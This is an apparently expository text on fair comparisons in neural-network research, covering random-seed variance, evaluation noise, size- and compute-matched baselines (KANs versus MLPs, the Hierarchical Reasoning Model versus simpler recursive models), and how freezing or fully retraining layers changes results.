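*Three-Phase Transformer* shows how convincing a result from a single seed can look. The design splits the list of numbers that represents each token into equal parts and rotates the numbers within each part between layers. The paper tests whether three parts work better than one. With 123 million parameters and seed 42, the three-part model had a perplexity of 16.063, compared with 16.166 for the one-part model, and it was ahead at all 30 evaluations during training.

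The author then trained both versions with two more seeds:

| Seed | Three parts | One part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.239 | 16.110 | +0.129 |
| 42 | 16.063 | 16.166 | −0.103 |
| 100 | 16.215 | 16.008 | +0.207 |
| Mean | 16.172 | 16.094 | +0.078 |

Lower perplexity is better, so the model with one part won with both new seeds and was slightly ahead on average. The 30 evaluations that showed the earlier lead all came from the same two runs, so they were not 30 independent pieces of evidence. A run that gets a lucky start can keep its advantage until the end.

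The standard error of the average difference is 0.093, and the author rightly concludes that the two versions are statistically indistinguishable, but this doesn't show that they are equally good. With three pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends 4.303 standard errors on either side of the average, from −0.32 to +0.48, so the three-part model could still be 2% better or 3% worse. The one-part model had led by 0.27 at 5.5 million parameters, and these runs can't rule out an equal lead at 123 million.

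Seed 42 wasn't lucky in general. In the smaller model with three parts, it gave the worst of five results.

The paper's main claim is that the whole design reduces perplexity by 7.2% compared with an ordinary transformer, from 17.31 to 16.06. The 16.06 is the best of three seeds, while the baseline ran only once. With the average of the three seeds, the improvement is 6.6%. On another measure of prediction error, the author estimates that the improvement is about nine times the noise in such a comparison, or about six times if the baseline is twice as noisy as the new design. Luck with seeds could explain the difference between one part of the design and three, but it is very unlikely to explain the main result.

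### Fine-tuning can fail outright

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller dataset. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. For several weeks, the team blamed disappointing scores on their training data and built five more datasets to fix the problem. Then they repeated one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

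The run with the low score got 35.6% on logic questions, compared with 56.2% and 54.0% in the other runs, and failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%. In one case, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead.

The researchers calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. These figures assume normally distributed scores, which is doubtful if most runs land near 76% and a few collapse. In that case, an average would mix the scores of successful runs with the failure rate, and reporting the two separately would be clearer. Three runs are too few to estimate the failure rate well, since one failure in three is compatible with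 a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.07 points for recognizing duplicate questions, but 18.2 points for one version of a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. (The paper calls these figures variances, but its formula gives a standard deviation.) Average accuracy on the second task was 69.6%, so some runs probably learned it while others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Results tended to vary more on smaller datasets, but the correlation was weak. No seed, including the reputedly lucky 42, was consistently the best across tasks.

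Zhou and colleagues also measured how often predictions changed with the seed. On BoolQ, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.24 points, yet the predictions of two runs typically differed on 5.2% of the questions. On a task about word meanings, they differed on 21%. Different predictions are therefore weak evidence that two architectures have learned different things. Only one of the team's two classifiers was right on 400 of the 10,000 photographs, but two runs of the unchanged baseline might have differed just as often.

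### Noise from the evaluation

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees a photograph, but a language model often chooses each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. Evaluating the same trained model twice can therefore give different scores. The Greek study avoided this by always taking the most probable token, so the spread between its three runs came from training.

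Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests. Scores varied by up to 15 points on a 30-question test and up to 13 points on a 40-question test. The paper describes the variation as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figures are probably ranges, because the standard deviation of a model's score can't exceed 9.1 points if it answers 30 questions independently. Either way, the variation is large enough to hide most improvements. Developers of several newer models had reported gains over the model they started from, but all of those gains fell within the range of the starting model's own scores.

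Scores also depend on the computer used. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, scores on the 30-question test differed by up to 8% for one model and 6% for another.

Reducing evaluation noise takes much less compute than reducing training noise, because it requires only more evaluations of the same model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten. If training contributes a standard deviation of 1.4 points and a single evaluation contributes 5, one evaluation of one trained model has a total standard deviation of 5.2 points. Averaging ten evaluations reduces this to 2.1, and more evaluations can bring it close to 1.4 but never below, because they all test the same trained model.

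### Reporting that a change made no difference

A paper that reports no improvement should say how large an improvement it could have missed. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* A layer's weights form a table of numbers, and some researchers believe that training works better if the rows are orthogonal, or at right angles to one another, so that no row duplicates another. Hu and colleagues divided the rows into blocks and required orthogonality only within each block. The version with one-row blocks served as the control, because each block had no other row to be orthogonal to. It was otherwise the same as the versions with larger blocks. In their smallest model, they also checked the learning rate separately for each block size.

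In that 360-million-parameter model, blocks of 8 rows changed the average loss by only 0.0008 to 0.0011 compared with the control, depending on the length of training. Blocks of 32 made it worse by 0.0037 to 0.0052. The paper gives the number of seeds, the loss for each seed and confidence intervals for the paired differences. A reader can use such an interval to see how large an improvement the runs rule out. For example, an interval from −0.001 to +0.003 for the change in loss would rule out an improvement of more than 0.001 at the chosen confidence level.

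The control's loss was 0.013 lower than that of a tuned standard training method, so the experiment was able to detect a useful improvement. Hu and colleagues report that with longer training, the penalty for blocks of 32 shrank to 0.0024, but that making up even this difference would take about 5% more training steps. A margin of 0.01 would therefore be far too wide for calling two of these models equivalent. As an exception to the paper's negative result, a looser variant helped slightly when applied to only some of the layers' weights, but the benefit faded as the models grew.

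### Errors that every run shares

Running more seeds can't reveal a fault that affects every run of the baseline. Hu and colleagues found such a fault when they re-examined POET, an earlier training method based on orthogonal transformations. The published code stored the baseline's parameters in a low-precision number format. With a more precise format, POET's advantage after short training fell from 0.031 to 0.009, and with longer training the baseline overtook it. If the noise was similar to what Kim and colleagues measured, ten seeds of each method would have put the original lead at more than eight standard errors and made it look conclusive.

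The main result of *Three-Phase Transformer* may have a similar weakness. While developing the smaller model, the author removed a fixed multiplier from the numbers representing each token, along with a learned factor that had come to cancel it. Perplexity fell 3%, from 14.40 to 13.97. The 123-million-parameter baseline, an ordinary transformer, still had the multiplier. If removing it would help the baseline too, part of the 7.2% improvement comes from that change rather than the three-part design. Training the baseline once without the multiplier would be more informative than repeating the existing baseline with ten more seeds, since a 3% change would be several times the noise floor.

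## Size-matched experiments: equal parameters, equal computation

The team can't tell from repeated runs whether its classifier improved because of the new block or because of the 200,000 parameters the block added. To separate the two effects, it builds a parameter-matched baseline by widening or deepening the original baseline until both models have the same number of parameters.

### Building a baseline of equal size

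For example, a small network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and 10 outputs has 5,050 + 2,550 + 510 = 8,110 parameters. Suppose the new block is a gate, an extra layer that turns the 50 outputs of the second hidden layer into 50 multipliers for those outputs. The gate adds 50 × 50 weights and 50 constants, raising the total to 10,660.

If both hidden layers of the baseline have w neurons, its parameter count is

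w² + 112w + 10

A width of 61 gives 10,563 parameters and a width of 62 gives 10,798. The team should choose 62, so that the small mismatch favours the baseline. Alternatively, it could add a third hidden layer of 50 neurons, which matches the gate's 2,550 parameters exactly. Either the wider or the deeper network may suit the task better, so it is safest to train both and keep the one with the better validation score. In larger networks, most weights connect one hidden layer to the next, so the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width. The team's million-parameter classifier would need to be only about 10% wider to gain 20% more parameters.

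Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per input. The network with the gate has 10,500 weights and uses about 21,000 FLOPs, and the baseline of width 62 uses about 21,300, so one baseline matches both parameters and computation. A single baseline can't match both when a network uses the same weights more than once. If the gate's layer ran three times in a row, the network would still have 10,660 parameters but would use about 31,000 FLOPs. A baseline with that much computation needs a width of 81 and has 15,643 parameters, 47% more than the network with the gate.

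In very large networks, changing only the number of layers, and not their width, allows just a coarse match. Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, needed a transformer to compare with a design that had 1,229 million parameters. At the chosen width of 4,096, each layer has 16 × 4,096² + 2 × 4,096 parameters, or about 268 million. (Han's formula has 14 instead of 16, but only 16 gives Han's total.) The closest match was a four-layer transformer with 1,280 million parameters, 4% more than the new design.

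### Equal parameters, equal FLOPs and equal time

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) gave the first full account of how these measures conflict in *The Efficiency Misnomer*. They compared an ordinary transformer with two variants. The Universal Transformer, which applies one stored layer many times, looked efficient for its parameter count but not for its FLOPs. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. It looked worse than the ordinary transformer at equal parameters but better at equal FLOPs or equal speed.

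Embeddings cause a similar problem. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 numbers each, the table has 50 million parameters, but reading in a token uses only one row and almost no arithmetic. ByT5, a model that reads text byte by byte, needs only a tiny table. Its designers moved the freed parameters to the transformer layers, where every parameter adds computation. Dehghani and colleagues point out that the resulting model was the same size as the model it was compared with but substantially slower.

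| New design | At equal parameters | At equal FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | New design gets more computation | Baseline gets more parameters |
| Mixture of experts | Baseline gets more computation | New design gets more parameters |
| Bytes instead of a large vocabulary | New design gets more computation | Baseline gets more parameters |

Models with similar parameter counts can use very different amounts of computation. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. One such model, with patches 8 pixels wide, has 86.5 million parameters and uses 78.5 billion FLOPs per picture. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has 95.3 million parameters and uses 0.93 billion FLOPs.

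Matching FLOPs can also produce a baseline that people would be unlikely to train in practice. Perceiver IO, a general-purpose architecture, shortens its input internally, which saves computation without removing parameters. To match its FLOPs, its designers shrank the baseline, a language model called BERT, to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Dehghani and colleagues doubt that such a small baseline is a fair test, and recommend reporting comparisons matched in several ways when no single match is fair.

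Running time depends on the order of the operations as well as their number. A graphics processor can do much of the arithmetic within a layer at once, but it must finish one layer before starting the next. Dehghani and colleagues compared a vision transformer of 48 layers with a shallower, wider one that had similar parameters and FLOPs. The deep model looked clearly better when judged by parameters or FLOPs, but not by time per picture. *The Framework Tax* (2023) likewise warns that parameters and FLOPs often fail to predict real speed. Time also has drawbacks as a measure, since it depends on the machine and on how well the program is written.

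Training time is especially easy to misuse. In one example from Dehghani and colleagues, a large image classifier trained on a short schedule led early but finished well below the same classifier trained on a long schedule. A claim that a new design is almost as accurate as the baseline in half the time therefore proves little if nobody has tuned the baseline for short training.

Which quantity to match depends on the claim. Models should have equal parameter counts if the claim is that a design makes better use of memory, and they should be timed on the same machine if the claim is about speed. A claim that a block can do something ordinary layers can't should hold at equal parameter counts and at equal FLOPs.

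### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks against multilayer perceptrons

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of the layers described so far, with one weight on each connection and a fixed nonlinear function in each neuron. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), introduced in April 2024, has a learned curve on each connection instead of a weight. The curve is usually a B-spline, which joins short polynomial pieces smoothly. Comparing the two networks at equal width is misleading because a curve needs more parameters and far more arithmetic than a weight.

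Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, worked out both costs. For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, whose curves have G intervals and polynomials of order K, the parameter counts are

KAN: d_in × d_out × (G + K + 3) + d_out

MLP: d_in × d_out + d_out

Apart from a small cost for the fixed nonlinear functions, the FLOPs are

KAN: d_in × d_out × [9K(G + 1.5K) + 2G − 2.5K + 3]

MLP: 2 × d_in × d_out

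With the common choice of G = 5 and K = 3, each connection in a KAN has 11 parameters and takes 262 FLOPs, compared with 1 parameter and 2 FLOPs in an MLP. A single KAN layer therefore has three possible matches:

| Layer with 100 inputs | Neurons | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN | 50 | 55,050 | 1,310,000 |
| MLP of equal width | 50 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| MLP of equal size | 545 | 55,045 | 109,000 |
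| MLP of equal computation | 6,550 | 661,550 | 1,310,000 |

Yu and colleagues trained MLPs and KANs of many sizes and compared the best results at each parameter count and each FLOP count. MLPs won on all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and six of eight tabular datasets. KANs won on one of the remaining tabular datasets and tied on the other. MLPs also won on one of two text datasets. On the second, KANs seemed ahead at equal parameters and MLPs at equal FLOPs.

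KANs did better at fitting mathematical formulas, where they won seven of eight tasks at equal parameters. At equal FLOPs, they won only two, MLPs won one, and the rest showed little difference. When Yu and colleagues put B-splines into MLPs, the MLPs matched or beat KANs on every formula. The splines also closed the gap on two tabular datasets where KANs had been ahead, but they barely helped with images. The benefit seems to come from learning the curve, which doesn't require a separate curve on every connection.

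The study recorded the best test score reached during training, which inflates the results of both architectures. It also searched more widely for KANs than for MLPs. On the tabular data, the listed options allow 24 MLP configurations and 288 KAN configurations, before counting learning rates. The larger search should have helped the KANs, so the MLPs' wins there are fairly convincing. The KANs' wins on formulas are less convincing, because they had twice as many configurations to choose from.

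Later comparisons seem to disagree with Yu and colleagues, but one that favored KANs gave them far more parameters than the MLPs, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, found that KANs were more accurate on 9 of 12 tabular datasets, and by 1.8 percentage points on average across all 12. They ran each model five times with fixed, untuned settings. They describe the two designs as having equivalent parameter complexity, but on most tasks they matched the width, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the KANs had about 16 times as many parameters. On a dataset of job interviews, the KAN had 7,012 parameters and the MLP had 433. An MLP of equal size would have had about 78 neurons per layer. On the largest dataset, the KAN took 629 seconds to train and the MLP took 2.

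Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) had the opposite mismatch in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, where networks predicted the air pressure at points on a wing section. The tuned KAN had 6,875 parameters and a mean squared error of 0.0012 on test data, compared with 0.00097 for an MLP with 725,249 parameters. They then trained smaller MLPs. Those similar in size to the KAN performed about as well as it did, or slightly worse, on the validation set. A slight lead is weak evidence for the KAN's design, because the KAN came from a much broader search than the small MLPs, which differed mainly in depth and width. Over most of the wing, the prediction depends smoothly on only three inputs, much like the formulas on which KANs did well in the earlier study.

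Jaraiz and colleagues also found KANs hard to train. Only 312 of 2,472 randomly chosen configurations converged, and some seeds gave very poor results even with the best settings. A comparison of the best KAN with the best MLP does not reflect this difficulty.

Researchers have also reported conflicting results on whether KANs forget more than MLPs. Yu and colleagues taught networks to recognize handwritten digits in three stages, with new digits in each. At 400,000 parameters, the MLP averaged 75.6% accuracy across the stages and the KAN 31.7%, because the KAN had completely forgotten the first two. In *A Preliminary Study on Continual Learning in Computer Vision Using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Cacciatore, Morelli and colleagues (2024) also matched parameters on handwritten digits, but found that a more efficient version of the KAN beat both the MLP and the original KAN. The result can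 therefore depend on the implementation, even at equal size.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, introduced a network (HRM) with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles such as mazes and Sudoku. It has two transformer modules, one fast and one slow, with four layers each. The fast module updates its internal state twice for every update by the slow module, and this whole cycle runs twice in one pass. An outer loop feeds the result back in for up to 16 passes, and training corrects the network after each one. The designers credited the results to the hierarchy of fast and slow modules, which they compared to the brain.

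HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% on a hidden set of tasks and called this impressive for such a small model (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, August 2025). It then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of about 27 million parameters and left the rest of the system unchanged. Without tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two were level with a single pass. HRM led with more passes, but its lead narrowed as the number of passes grew.

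Even that small lead may not come from the hierarchy. A score near 40% on the 400 public evaluation tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 5-point gap is not large. HRM also used more computation, because it runs a four-layer module six times per pass, equivalent to 24 layers, while eight ordinary layers with the same number of parameters run once. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and expanded the fast one to eight layers. Their version performed as well as HRM or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

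The outer loop mattered far more. ARC Prize found that allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using extra passes during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one.

The replacement transformer was therefore "plain" only inside the loop. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five architectures over 16 steps. HRM and two simpler transformers that reuse their layers steadily corrected their answers, while a plain transformer and a GRU (an older design) stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. Repetition helps on these puzzles, but two modules running at different speeds don't seem to be necessary.

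ARC Prize also drew attention to HRM's table of puzzle embeddings, which its reported size of 27 million parameters probably leaves out. HRM receives an input grid and a puzzle identifier, without the puzzle's worked examples, and looks up a learned embedding for that identifier. Each rotated or recoloured copy of a puzzle has its own embedding. If all 960 training tasks had 1,000 copies and each embedding had 512 numbers, the table would hold about 490 million parameters. Both models in ARC Prize's experiment used the same table, so the comparison between them remains fair, but comparing HRM's 27 million parameters with the size of a large language model is more doubtful.

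HRM's designers told ARC Prize that replacing the identifiers with worked examples would be a complex engineering problem. In their earlier tests, worked examples had done well on larger datasets of this kind, but identifiers had done much better on the small ARC dataset. ARC Prize did not repeat those tests. The reply explains why HRM uses a lookup table, but it doesn't address the result with the ordinary transformer.

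### A smaller model without the hierarchy

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and replaced both modules with a single network of two layers, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). With 7 million parameters it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.3% for HRM, and 85.3% on hard mazes, compared with 74.5%. The design won first place among the papers in the *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) competition. The lead on ARC-AGI-1 is again small for 400 tasks, but a version with 5 million parameters had a much larger lead on difficult Sudoku puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of that version at a time:

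| Version | Sudoku accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% | 27 million |
| TRM | 87.4% | 5 million |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4% | 10 million |
| TRM with four layers and half the repetitions | 79.5% | 10 million |
| TRM without averaging its weights over training | 79.9% | 5 million |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% | 5 million |

Splitting the network in two, as in HRM, doubled the parameters and lowered accuracy by 5 points, perhaps because more parameters made it easier to memorize the only 1,000 training puzzles. The last row shows a much larger effect. To save memory, HRM calculates its weight changes from only the last two module runs of each pass, while TRM uses a full cycle of seven. With HRM's shortcut, TRM was hardly better than HRM. Most of the 32-point lead on Sudoku therefore depends on how the network learns from its repeated steps, which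 a comparison of parameter counts would not have shown. TRM also averaged its weights over training, which HRM didn't, so even the comparison at similar depth isn't purely about architecture.

### The same idea in a language model

Han adapted HRM's two modules from solving puzzles to predicting text and obtained two results that seem to contradict each other. In the first, with fixed settings and three seeds, the four-layer transformer had the lower average loss, 4.697 against 4.896 for the hierarchical model. In the second, Han tried eight configurations of each, and the best hierarchical model had the lower loss, 4.308 against 4.543.

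The learning rates explain most of the reversal. In the first comparison, which Han describes as using equal settings, the transformer had a learning rate of 0.0001 and the hierarchical model only 0.0000408. The later search included almost the same two settings, which gave losses of 4.687 and 4.920, close to the first result. The hierarchical model did best at 0.00015, nearly four times its rate in the first comparison.

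That rate was also the highest one Han tried for the hierarchical model, so a wider search might have increased its lead. The transformer did best at 0.0002, inside the range tested for it. The search used only one seed, but the standard deviations between seeds in the first comparison were 0.004 and 0.009, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.235.

In a separate set of Han's experiments, the hierarchical model had losses between 4.177 and 4.226 with what appear to be the same settings that gave 4.308 in the search. The largest difference, 0.131, is over half the claimed lead and far larger than the variation between seeds, so some unreported detail of the setup probably changed. The hierarchical model still beat the transformer's best result in all these runs, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

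The baseline is another reason to doubt the comparison. A two-layer transformer with 743 million parameters reached a loss of 4.509, lower than the four-layer transformer's best. Han suggests that the larger model needed more training. Each model was trained on at most about 740 million tokens, fewer than one per parameter, so the comparison mostly shows which design learns faster early in training.

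The comparison with the four-layer transformer also doesn't match computation. The hierarchical model took 4.47 times as long to process a text, and Han estimates that each training step took two to three times as long. In the same time, the transformer could have trained for 20,000 to 30,000 steps instead of 10,000. Han also compared the hierarchical model with a 12-layer transformer at roughly equal training FLOPs, and the hierarchical model won by 1.16 after 10,000 steps. But the larger transformer trained unstably and Han tried only two learning rates for it, so it wasn't a strong baseline either.

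Han also claims that the hierarchical model needs 2.5 gigabytes of memory for its weights and the four-layer transformer needs 5.1. This can't be right for two models of nearly equal size stored at the same precision. Han measured their peak memory at 2,656 and 2,698 megabytes.

Han's main evidence for the hierarchy is a comparison with a Universal Transformer of almost equal size, which repeats a single block. The hierarchical model reached a loss of 4.18, while the Universal Transformer stayed near 7.6. Parameter count can't explain this gap, but the Universal Transformer might have failed to train properly. A smaller version with 474 million parameters reached a lower loss, 6.4, and the largest one started at 139, far above the 10.8 expected from guessing evenly among all tokens. The hierarchical model also had gates that controlled each update, so the two designs differed in more than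 their speeds.

Han's ablations include a more direct test. The loss was 4.202 in the standard design, where the slow module updates at every third step, and 4.081 when it updated at every step, so that both modules ran at the same speed. The single-speed version did better with a third as many fast steps. It also calculated its weight changes from a larger share of those steps, which may account for some of the improvement.

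## Adding a layer to a trained network: training the new part or everything

The networks in the size-matched comparisons started from random parameters. Many teams instead start from a trained network, which saves most of the computation. They add a layer at the end or between existing layers, then train either the new layer alone or the whole network. The same designs can rank in opposite orders depending on which of these they train.

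### The networks a fair test needs

Suppose the team adds its block to the trained classifier and retrains every layer, and the score rises from 92.0% to 92.6%. The team needs several other networks to separate the effect of the block's design from the effects of extra training and extra size. One of these has a plain layer, which is an ordinary layer of the same size as the block, in the same place. The accuracies below are invented, and we assume enough seeds to make differences of 0.1 points reliable.

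| Network | Parameters that training changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old network, untouched | None | 92.0% |
| Old network, trained equally longer | 1 million | 92.4% |
| Plain layer added, old layers frozen | 200,000 | 92.1% |
| Plain layer added, full retraining | 1.2 million | 92.6% |
| New block added, old layers frozen | 200,000 | 92.3% |
| New block added, full retraining | 1.2 million | 92.6% |
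| Whole new design, trained from scratch | 1.2 million | 92.5% |

Longer training alone raises the old network's score by 0.4 points, so only 0.2 points of the 0.6-point gain can come from adding a layer. A plain layer also adds those 0.2 points when the whole network is retrained, so in that case they come from the extra size, and the block's design adds nothing.

With the old layers frozen, the block beats the plain layer by 0.2 points. Both additions have the same number of parameters and the old layers didn't change, so the block evidently makes better use of fixed features, the numbers that the old layers compute from each photograph. It might suit someone who can't retrain the whole network. Training the old layers too raises the block's score by another 0.3 points.

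Training the design from scratch removes the influence of the inherited parameters. The resulting network needs its own baseline, one with 1.2 million parameters that is also trained from scratch. A block could do well in this test but badly when added to a trained network, because the old layers learned to work without it.

For the same number of training steps, training only the new block takes less computation than training the whole network. Calculating the predictions takes about a third of the FLOPs in a full training step, and working out the parameter changes takes the rest. If the block is at the end of the network, the frozen layers are only needed for calculating the predictions. A step then takes about 44% of the computation of a full step, so at equal FLOPs the frozen version could train for more than twice as many steps.

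The block's position also matters because it changes the inputs to any frozen layers after it, while the outputs of frozen layers before it stay the same. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested the effect of such changes while training an image network on a new task with 70% of its neurons frozen. A carefully chosen set of frozen neurons preserved 57.3% accuracy on the old task when Aguilar cut the connections leading into them from trainable neurons. With those connections in place, the chosen set preserved less accuracy than a random set.

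### A ranking that depends on what trains

Shermin, Teng and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Transfer Learning with ImageNet Trained Classification Layer*, appended layers of four sizes to AlexNet, an older image network, and trained it to recognize 200 species of bird. They repeated the experiment with different numbers of old layers frozen:

| Neurons in the added layer | All but the last old layer frozen | All layers trained |
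|---|---|---|
| 512 | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| 1,024 | 66.2% | 68.4% |
| 2,048 | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| 4,096 | 66.7% | 66.8% |

The largest layer did best with most of the network frozen and worst with everything trained, but the evidence for a true reversal is modest. With about 2,950 test photographs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the largest layer's lead with most of the network frozen could easily be chance. Its 2.4-point deficit with everything trained is about twice the standard error of a difference between separate samples. Shermin and colleagues also used the same learning rates for every size, which may not have suited the largest.

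Their best result, 70.9%, came from a compromise in which only the first two old layers stayed frozen. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they probably chose this compromise by its test score.

### Layers that learned to work together

One reason for such disagreements is that neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, isolated this effect with a control. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into two groups of 500, each group with about 645,000 pictures, and trained an eight-layer network on each group. For the control, they copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, gave the remaining layers new random parameters, and trained those layers on the same pictures that network was trained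 on.

The result is called a "selffer" network. Its task hadn't changed, and the original network already had later layers that worked well with the frozen ones, so any loss of accuracy comes from the difficulty of finding such layers again.

With one or two frozen layers, the selffer networks matched the original accuracy of 62.5%. With three to six they did worse, especially with four or five, and with seven their accuracy almost returned to the original level. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that layers in the middle of the network had co-adapted, meaning that they relied on each other in ways that couldn't be relearned by training only the layers above the frozen ones. When all the layers were trained, the drop in accuracy disappeared.

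The main experiment used frozen layers from the network trained on the other 500 categories. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, the third slightly less well, and later ones clearly worse. Comparison with the selffer networks showed that lost co-adaptation explained most of the loss for layers three to five, while features specialized to the old categories mattered more for layers six and seven. Without this control, the whole loss could easily have been blamed on specialized features.

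Full retraining reversed the result. Networks that began with layers from the other group and then had all their layers trained beat networks trained only on the target group by an average of 1.6 points. Longer training explains little of this gain. The retrained networks had trained for 900,000 steps in total, compared with 450,000 for the original networks, but they still led the fully retrained selffer networks, which had also trained for 900,000 steps, by 1.4 points. Each network took 9.5 days to train on one graphics processor, and the experiment covered only four random splits, so the averages are more reliable than the results for individual layers.

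Later work supports some of these conclusions. *Multifaceted Analysis of Fine-Tuning in Deep Model for Visual Recognition* (2019) found that training all layers worked best even with limited data, and that co-adaptation caused less trouble when the old and new tasks were similar. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) disputes the view that the first layers always transfer well.

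Freezing earlier layers doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Forward Thinking*, Hettinger, Christensen and colleagues (2017) built networks one layer at a time to recognize handwritten digits, freezing each layer before adding the next, and compared them with identical networks trained all at once. Training everything together was slightly more accurate with ordinary fully connected layers. The layer-by-layer method did better with convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image, and reached 99.72% accuracy. Hettinger and colleagues describe tuning the two methods separately only in the fully connected test, so tuning may explain part of the convolutional result.

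### Full retraining can damage useful features

Full retraining can also do harm that doesn't show up on the usual test set. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, attached a new final layer, or head, to pretrained image networks. They tested each network on pictures like those in its training set and on pictures that differed from them. For example, a network trained on sketches also had to recognize the same objects in photographs and paintings.

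| What trained | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The figures are averages over six familiar datasets and ten shifted ones. For most datasets, Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates for full retraining and ran each setting with three seeds, so a badly chosen learning rate or an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the results.

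They argue that training changes the features for inputs like the training examples but barely changes them for other inputs. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained layers compute b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is already the right answer. The new head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

If only the head trains, v rises to 1 and the network is right everywhere. If everything trains in very small steps, v and b₁ both rise until their product is 1, which happens at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Nothing in the training data affects b₂, so it stays at 1. The network then predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits the training data perfectly, but the coefficient on x₂ is 21% too low. Training the head first prevents this, because the error is already zero when the other parameters start training.

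This damage depends on good pretrained features and a large difference between the training and test data. Full retraining scored higher on the two shifted datasets that most resembled the training images. It also scored higher on shifted data in a test with a weaker pretrained network, 71% to 66%.

A new block with random parameters could cause similar damage, and two kinds of block might cause different amounts of it. The team could therefore include a version that trains the block first and then the whole network, and train the plain layer on the same schedule. They could also test on unfamiliar photographs to see whether a gain on the usual test set came from changes that damaged useful features the network had already learned.

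### Blocks that start by doing nothing

A new block with random parameters distorts the numbers that pass through it, so the network's score drops before training begins. A short experiment then partly measures how quickly each design recovers from that drop. Identity initialization avoids this by setting the block's starting parameters so that its output equals its input. The enlarged network then starts with the same predictions as the old one, which the team can check before training.

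*LLaMA Pro* (2024) applies the method to LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 32 transformer blocks. It divides the blocks into eight groups of four and adds to each group a copy of its last block, for a total of 40. A transformer block adds two corrections to its input, one from attention, which combines information from different tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network. A final weight matrix produces each correction. *LLaMA Pro* set these matrices to zero in the new blocks, so both corrections started at zero.

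The matrices can still learn, because the change to a weight depends on the number it multiplies, which isn't zero. The block's other weights begin to change once the matrices have moved. Setting the block's normalization factors to zero would also make the corrections zero, but it could prevent the block from learning at all, because the feed-forward part multiplies two quantities. If both are zero, a small change to either leaves the product at zero.

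The developers trained only the new blocks, about 1 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The model's score rose from 13.1% to 28.7% on HumanEval's programming problems and from 46.9% to 47.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. CodeLLaMA-7B, a programming model with all its parameters retrained, scored 33.5% on HumanEval but only 31.1% on MMLU.

This suggests that freezing the old blocks protected general knowledge, but CodeLLaMA trained on 500 billion tokens of different data, which could also explain the result. The comparison with the untouched LLaMA2-7B can't separate the effect of the added blocks from that of the new training data. A more informative control would be LLaMA2-7B with all its original parameters trained on the same 80 billion tokens.

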